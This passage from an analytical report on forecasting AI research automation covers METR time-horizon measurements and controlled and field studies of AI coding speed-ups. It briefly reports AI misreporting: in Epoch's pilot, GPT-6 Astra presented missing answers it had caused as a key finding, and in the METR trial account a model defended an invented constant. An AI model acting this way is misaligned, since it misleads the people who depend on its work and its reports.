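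The parallel would still apply if AI companies depend on the outside world to make progress. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this dependence as a central difference from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated exchange between research and real use. If models need to learn from hospitals, law firms or physical experiments, slow adoption there will slow the companies too.

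Kapoor and Narayanan also mention limits on computing power, and they expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet. For example, few people saw energy supply as a constraint on AI before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is a reasonable precedent, but it gives no way to estimate when the next bottleneck will appear or how long it will last, and AI could help remove that bottleneck.

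### What they concede and what would change their minds

People who hold this view concede that AI can already do a lot. Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents can now do the engineering that AI research requires. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes the team's earlier test, in which an agent developed an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says AI tools are "abruptly transforming" engineering and research jobs and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but argues that self-improvement won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

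Kapoor and Narayanan say that if the remaining bottlenecks prove easy to remove, we should expect "dramatic returns" to AI progress. They intend to watch how quickly training and better tools overcome the agents' lack of judgement, and whether progress on checkable tasks spreads to other areas. Repeating the NeurIPS experiment with newer models and more papers would be the most direct test. If expert authors began accepting the agents' work, that would refute the claim that agents can't do open-ended research, but not the argument about other bottlenecks.

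It is less clear how far an estimate like METR's should change Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In their 2025 essay, they described what they saw as the median outcome and did not try to quantify probabilities. A company that doubles its pace of progress for one year could be at the start of explosive progress, or it could be benefiting from faster work on tasks whose results can be checked, before the harder parts slow it down.

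## The view that forecasts should rest on what AI does alone

Studies of assisted programmers compare how long people take with and without AI. When a coding agent does the whole task, there is no person to time. People who hold the third view conclude that we can learn little about automation from assisted work, and that forecasters should measure what agents can do alone and extrapolate from that.

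Their argument is partly about timing. The measured speed-up can stay small for years while agents improve but still need someone to check everything, then rise quickly once people can leave them alone. A forecaster who watched only the speed-up would miss the improvement during those years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk thresholds also cover AI that works without people.

The usual measure of what AI can do alone is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The AI Futures Project has since given more weight to the coding speed-up.

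### How METR computes a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that a program could score. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

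METR first timed professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks without AI. They earned bonuses for finishing and for being quick. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. It had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times with the same tools as the people, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

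The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time *t*. Fitting the curve gives *h* and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80% on the same curve.

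Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Because 15 is roughly a quarter of 59, β comes out at about 1 and the formula simplifies to 59 ÷ (59 + *t*), with *t* in minutes. That gives these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 66% |
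| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

A model with a one-hour horizon therefore still fails a third of half-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent works on it. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR researcher David Rein discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). An agent may finish a task of that length much sooner, or run for longer and fail.

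### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 METR reported that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. They reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

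*METR time horizons now 10x year* had already found the tenfold rate after METR revised its tasks for Time Horizon 1.1. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of computing budgets and had less room to expand. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet. However, the rise from 59 minutes to 27 hours over about 20 months is one doubling every 4.3 months, which is slower than tenfold a year. The tasks changed in between, so the two end points aren't strictly comparable.

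The faster trend brings the forecast forward by about two years. Kwa, West and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 working hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. Extrapolating the 2019–2025 trend, they expected AI to reach it in late 2029, with an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach the milestone in September 2027.

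The 2025 paper also predicted substantial automation of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours. The horizon is now that long, and METR's assessment of Anthropic fits the prediction. This gives some support to forecasting from horizons, although METR made both the prediction and the assessment.

### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

An AI agent can write code that passes automatic tests but isn't good enough to use. METR measured how often this happens in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), using 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read the passing code, they found none that a project could merge as it stood. Common faults were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average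 to fix a passing attempt, compared with 1.3 hours to do the task by hand, so the agent's work was still useful, but only with a person to finish it.

METR ran a larger test for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

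These agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one try. A human programmer would have used the reviewer's comments to correct the code, and an agent could probably have fixed many of the faults too. The rejections show that a test score overstates how much finished work an agent delivers, but they can't show how much better it would do in a normal review.

### Work that people grade

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

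Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to colleagues, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure because somebody has to find and repair the other 35%, which may include the hardest parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

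The November results, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), showed a large improvement from only one of the two companies. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. But Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A score of zero fully automated tasks is less surprising if the test keeps dropping tasks that AI can do.

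Models have improved faster on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

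The best agent therefore still fails on most projects, but the success rate has risen sixteenfold in 13 months. This is the best evidence that rapid improvement extends beyond tasks that a program can score, though it doesn't extend evenly. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

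### Objections to extending the curve

Critics object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Most need little background knowledge, few involve other people, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, with points for features such as novelty, limited resources and changing conditions. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

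METR replies that agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues split the tasks into two halves by messiness. Agents did worse on the messier half, but on tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both. That is reassuring about moderately messy tasks, but even the messiest ones in the sample were less messy than writing a research paper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a reason for caution, because the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks.

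An error in the level of agents' horizon affects a forecast very differently from an error in its growth rate. If agents' true horizon on real work is a tenth of METR's figure, any milestone arrives 3.3 doublings later, which is a delay of one year at the current rate. If the horizon on real work doubles half as often, reaching any milestone takes twice as long, so the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

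The writer Ramez Naam argues that both errors are present. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's curve with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold error in level alone would mean a delay of about 18 months. The more serious problem for this view is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

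However, Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the same models, and the conversion could account for part of the gap. He also has no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models improved most on Epoch's tasks. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to establish a slower trend, but such data are more useful for forecasting automated research than results from another set of tidy tasks would be.

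Another objection is that METR has few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so they could not measure a horizon of 27 hours well. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

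Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But METR's published data can't rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time too.

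The hardest objection to answer is that AI capability has no natural scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but, unlike degrees of temperature, can't show how far apart they are. Hours may not solve this problem, even though they look like a better unit than test scores, because going from one hour to two may not be the same size of improvement as going from ten to twenty.

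The statistician William Fithian tested this on 228 of METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. The finding weakens the case for a single straight trend since 2019, but it doesn't explain away the recent growth, which has all been above 30 minutes.

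An AI that could do every task expert humans can do, however long the task takes them, would have an infinite horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues point out that the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before such an AI arrived, so a straight extrapolation could underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

### How a long horizon can go with a small speed-up

A 27-hour horizon seems inconsistent with modest gains for programmers, partly because it measures how long tasks take METR's human testers, who are skilled but new to each task. When METR tried five real problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and agents' success matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. If that ratio applied generally, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for someone who knows the code well.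 OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which is consistent with that range if OpenAI

measured its own researchers' time.

Explaining the task and checking the result also take time. Suppose an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on a repair that would take a contractor five hours but takes the project's maintainer one. The maintainer spends 20 minutes describing the repair and checking the agent's work, and does the repair by hand if the agent fails. The average is 20 minutes plus half of 60, or 50 minutes, so the speed-up factor is only 1.2. The gain would disappear if describing and checking took 30 minutes, and the maintainer would be slower with AI if they took longer. Something like this could explain the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial, when the best models already had a horizon of about an hour.

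The speed-up for this repair rises as the agent becomes more reliable:

| Agent's chance of success | Maintainer's average time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 1.2 |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 1.9 |
| 95% | 23 minutes | 2.6 |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 3.0 |

Once the agent always succeeds at this repair, a longer horizon doesn't speed it up further. The factor can rise above 3 only if the maintainer spends less time describing and checking, and the agent works alone only when the maintainer stops checking. Skipping the check may already be reasonable for a small repair with thorough tests. It would have been a mistake in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, where only someone who looked at the empty answers could have known that the finding was false.

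## Do developers finish tasks sooner? The controlled experiments

The maintainer and the times in that example were invented. Since 2022, researchers have timed real programmers, letting some use AI and asking others to work without it. The early trials found that AI saved time, but a trial in early 2025 found that it slowed developers down. A follow-up later that year suggested that AI saved time again, but the size of the saving is uncertain because so many developers avoided working without AI.

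### The first trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran the first trial in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. They recruited 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly chose 45 to use Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed 12 automated tests, which they could see in advance. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking over two and a half hours.

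The freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot users needed 55.8% less time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89% less time, or from 1.27 to 9.1 times as fast. The trial is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped with this task but poor evidence of how much. The averages leave out people who never finished. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would raise the Copilot group's average and understate the tool's benefit. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

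Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task in the summer of 2024. The engineers started with ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logged messages from a fictional product, then update the tests and build files. Half of them could use three of Google's internal AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to the surrounding code and wrote code from instructions.

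Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with a range from 40% less to 3% more. The difference was statistically significant only before this adjustment. Google was testing its own tools, which the researchers acknowledge could have introduced some bias.

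Paradis and colleagues compare their result with the 26% rise in pull requests that Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found by pooling the three company trials, which had 4,867 developers in total. The two figures are similar, but Paradis and colleagues measured time per task, while Cui and colleagues measured output during ordinary work.

### METR's trial with experienced maintainers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, saw weaknesses in both kinds of trial. Writing a simple web server is unlike most programming, and the model behind Copilot had probably been trained on many similar programs. The number of pull requests can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers therefore designed a trial for METR that used real work but defined each task before deciding whether the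 developer could use AI for it.

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then assigned each task by simulated coin toss, allowing AI for 136 tasks and prohibiting it for 110. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

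When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including corrections after a colleague's review.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. To get this figure, Becker and colleagues fitted the following equation:

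log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(forecast)

Here AI is 1 if the developer may use it and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of the time needed without AI. The change in time is *e* to the power *b*, minus 1. The published figures correspond to a *b* of about 0.174 with a standard error of about 0.079. The values 1.96 standard errors below and above *b* are 0.019 and 0.329, which convert to increases in time of 2% and 39%.

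The equation includes the forecast to adjust for the size of each task. The tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly larger. Developers expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. Comparing average times without this adjustment would have given a slowdown of 34%.

Developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. The trial therefore measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, and the effect of using it may have been somewhat larger. Sixteen developers are also too few to represent programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues don't claim they do.

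### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists forecasting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists 38%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the developers' forecast with the result and finds that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers expected. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have expected to spend 76 minutes with it but would have spent 119.

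The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and they hardly changed their minds after using it for dozens of hours.

Freelancers in the Copilot trial made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much the tool helped. Those who used it guessed, on average, that it had made them 35% more productive, although they needed less than half as much time as the control group. The control group gave the same average guess after only watching a one-minute demonstration. Using Copilot taught people little about how much time it saved, perhaps because they did the task only once and couldn't see how long it would have taken without the tool.

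These trials show that forecasters can't correct survey results by applying a fixed discount. Overestimates may still be more common than underestimates. In the literature review by Wittig and colleagues, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. Those results come from different studies with different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much developers typically overestimate.

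### Why AI slowed the maintainers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on nine. Many of the comparisons involve small groups of tasks, so none is conclusive by itself.

One likely cause is that much of the AI's work was not good enough to use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the code and solved it by hand. In the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI, that comes to about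 15 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts.

The developers also knew their projects so well that AI could add little to what they knew. AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had often done before than on unfamiliar ones. One developer, who had never used a certain feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said the agent could not possibly do better than the person who maintained a very specialized part of the code.

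The size and age of the projects probably made this worse. Developers reported that the AI made stray changes in large files and often edited the wrong place. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer might know that a strange-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it, but the model would not have that information.

Developers kept using AI when they were free to stop, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial. The simplest explanation is that they thought it was helping. Some may also have preferred easier work to faster work. One developer said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, but another noticed no difference.

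The data mostly don't support the popular explanation that developers slowed down because they were inexperienced with the tool. The 44% who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody seemed to get faster over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, which could mean the skill takes a long time to learn. But this is only one person, who might also have become slower at working without AI.

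Developers may also have done more work on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast size of the task, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Extra work doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest. The pull requests seemed similar in quality. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections with AI and 9 without, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

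Several checks on the experiment also support the result. Becker and colleagues found forbidden AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings. Developers who completed all their assigned tasks slowed down by 21%. Times taken from the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from self-reported times for the same tasks. A few pull requests had not yet been reviewed, but even under extreme assumptions about how long their corrections would take, the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

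One participant later published a detailed account that fits these findings. The participant had maintained a program of about a million lines that imitates a web browser, and completed 19 tasks for the trial over a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. The agent repeatedly failed to follow the project's conventions, even though neighbouring folders were full of examples. A model also generated a constant that was not in the web standard it was supposed to follow, then produced arguments for keeping it. One AI-allowed task took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, but the participant also misjudged tasks done by hand, and warned against concluding much from single cases.

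One participant found writing dozens of similar tests more engaging with the agent, because getting it to do everything became a kind of game. They doubted that this was faster, and saw more promise in running several agents at once and reviewing each one's work in turn. Some developers were working that way by METR's next trial, which made their time harder to measure.

### The late-2025 trial

METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and some of the new developers' projects were smaller and younger. The design was much the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common.

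The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than these estimates, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data.

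Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Others joined but held back tasks. To explain why, one compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four:

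| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| Seven tasks, after withholding three of the best for AI | 14 | 13 | 7% |

Even a perfectly run trial on the seven submitted tasks would measure a 7% saving, although AI saves this developer 20% across all ten. The bias can even make a saving look like a slowdown. If the first six tasks took 10% longer with AI, the saving across all ten would still be 14%, but the trial would measure a 1% increase in time.

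Unfinished tasks could add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers tended to abandon the longest ones, the tasks they completed without AI would be unusually quick, and the study would underestimate how much time AI saves.

Running several agents at once also makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. Suppose a repair takes 90 minutes by hand. With an agent it takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer spends only 20 minutes on it and the other 40 on something else. The speed-up factor is 1.5 if the developer reports the full hour and 4.5 if they report only the 20 minutes. The trial had no reliable way to tell which of the two a developer had reported.

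METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the study, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI. The lower pay may also have put some people off regardless of their views on AI. Some of the differences in time may reflect differences in the work, since developers reported that AI sometimes changed the quality of the code and how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

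TFD (2026), an outside analyst, used METR's published data to try to estimate the size of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

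TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample. Averaging the observed and assumed gains gave a saving of about 20%, or a speed-up factor of 1.25. TFD deliberately chose values that would make the correction large, but the true saving could still be larger, because nobody knows whether the missing tasks resemble the ones in the data. A few tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2 would raise the average gain well beyond anything TFD assumed.

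### METR's change of design

METR concluded that the second trial was unreliable and began looking for other methods, each with drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade keen AI users to work without AI for a while. Giving every developer the same task would stop them from withholding tasks, but it would bring back the artificial exercises that the first METR trial had tried to avoid. METR could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would also prevent developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise because people differ so much in speed. METR also plans to use records of real work and questionnaires, and has since surveyed workers about the value of what they produce.

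Other researchers have also struggled to keep people from using AI. In a pilot study reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Trials that compare AI with no AI are therefore getting harder to run just as forecasters need current figures for the coding speed-up.

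### Learning a new library

Anthropic announced Shen and Tamkin's main trial as a study of how quickly developers pick up a new skill. The 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. Half the programmers could ask a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions.

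The two groups' average times did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.391). All the AI users completed both exercises, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. Both groups then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored about 4 points lower. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Four people who let it write everything finished in about 20 minutes on average, while four who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code took 31. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so these small groups may have differed in ability too.

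In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI did save time. People without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of them finished. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone hints about the syntax, and the main trial showed no clear difference in speed. The measured gain therefore depends partly on how well the instructions serve people working without AI. An assistant may save less time at a company with good documentation than at one where programmers have to work everything out themselves.

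### Agents compared with simpler AI tools

Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, and an agent that edits the files itself may reasonably be expected to help more. Some researchers have compared agents with simpler AI tools, so that nobody has to work without AI. *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, from RDEL's newsletter on software engineering research, describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI. Twenty experienced Copilot users tried realistic tasks with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands. They solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Among people who solved a task, the agent also cut active working time by about half.

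In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the rest had a chatbot that could only give short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

Everyone then had to add features to their own program with only the limited chatbot, and most of the advantage disappeared. The students who had used the agent still did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. They also scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked.

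The agent's lead depended heavily on when timing stopped, so it is risky to treat a faster first version as a lasting gain. Students who keep using the agent might never notice a drawback, but code at work usually passes to other people. Borg (2025) therefore had developers extend code that others had written with or without AI, which tests maintainability more than speed.

These comparisons don't include work done without AI, so they can't be converted into the speed-up factors that forecasters use. An agent could beat a weaker tool and still be slower than an expert working by hand. The students' agent and the tool it was compared with also both ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how the agents available in late 2026 would perform.

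### What explains the spread

The trials that measured time with and without AI gave these results:

| Developers and tools | Work | Speed-up factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 freelancers, Copilot, 2022 | One toy web server | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| 96 Google engineers, internal tools, 2024 | One logging service | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| 16 maintainers, mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 246 tasks in their own projects | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
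| 10 of those maintainers, late-2025 tools | Tasks in their own projects | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 47 other open-source developers, late-2025 tools | Tasks in their own projects | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Wittig and colleagues searched the literature for explanations of such differences and found little they could compare. Of 27 studies that explicitly examined productivity, only 15 discussed anything that might have made the effect larger or smaller. Those 15 named 44 such factors in total, 21 of which appeared only in the paper by Becker and colleagues. Three factors were each discussed in at least four papers: the developer's experience, experience with AI tools, and the complexity of the work.

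Junior developers tend to gain more from AI, while findings about senior developers conflict. In the Copilot trial, the tool saved developers about 8 fewer minutes for each extra year of experience, though this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). At Google, seniority made no clear difference to the gain.

The results may seem to conflict partly because general experience is being treated as the same thing as knowledge of a particular program. Both the Google engineers and METR's maintainers were experienced, but the Google engineers were new to the code and probably saved time, while the maintainers knew their code extremely well and lost time. Within METR's trial, the same people also lost more time on familiar kinds of task. However, the programmers who were new to Trio saved no clear amount of time, so unfamiliarity doesn't guarantee a gain.

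Wittig and colleagues report that gains are generally smaller on more complex work. The first three rows of the table fit that pattern, but the last two fit it less well. The new recruits in METR's second trial worked partly on smaller and younger projects, where AI should have helped more, yet they saved less time than the returning maintainers. This is only weak evidence against complexity as an explanation, because the two groups' ranges overlap and different kinds of people may have stayed away from each group.

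Better tools are the most convincing explanation for the change between METR's two trials, because ten developers took part in both. The speed-up factor rose from 0.84 to 1.22, an increase of about 45%. If we treat the trials as independent, the 95% range for that increase is about 5% to 100%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tools may not account for the whole increase, because six of the original developers did not return and everyone worked on new tasks. But the missing tasks probably made the later figure too low, in which case the true increase was larger.

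This increase is more useful for forecasting automation than either trial's estimate of the speed-up. It supports the AI Futures Project's assumption that the coding speed-up is growing, but two estimates are too few to show whether the growth is exponential. They also can't provide a starting value for late 2026, because the tools have changed again since the trials.

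## Does more software get finished? Output and code review in the field

Field studies use records of people's normal work, so unlike METR's trials, they don't depend on anyone agreeing to work without AI. They can also follow a code change after its author finishes it, through review and release to users. But people in these studies choose when and how heavily to use AI, so researchers have to estimate how much those people would have produced without it.

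### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 196,212 pull requests. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

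The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Changes in staff don't explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by a factor of 2.3. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

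An official target gives developers a reason to inflate the count, so the researchers looked for signs of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split their work into smaller pieces. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so developers didn't pad the count with routine maintenance.

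These checks make it unlikely that developers gamed the target, but they don't show how useful the extra code was. AI tools tend to write longer code, and some of the additional fixes may have been for bugs that AI had introduced.

### How much of the increase AI caused

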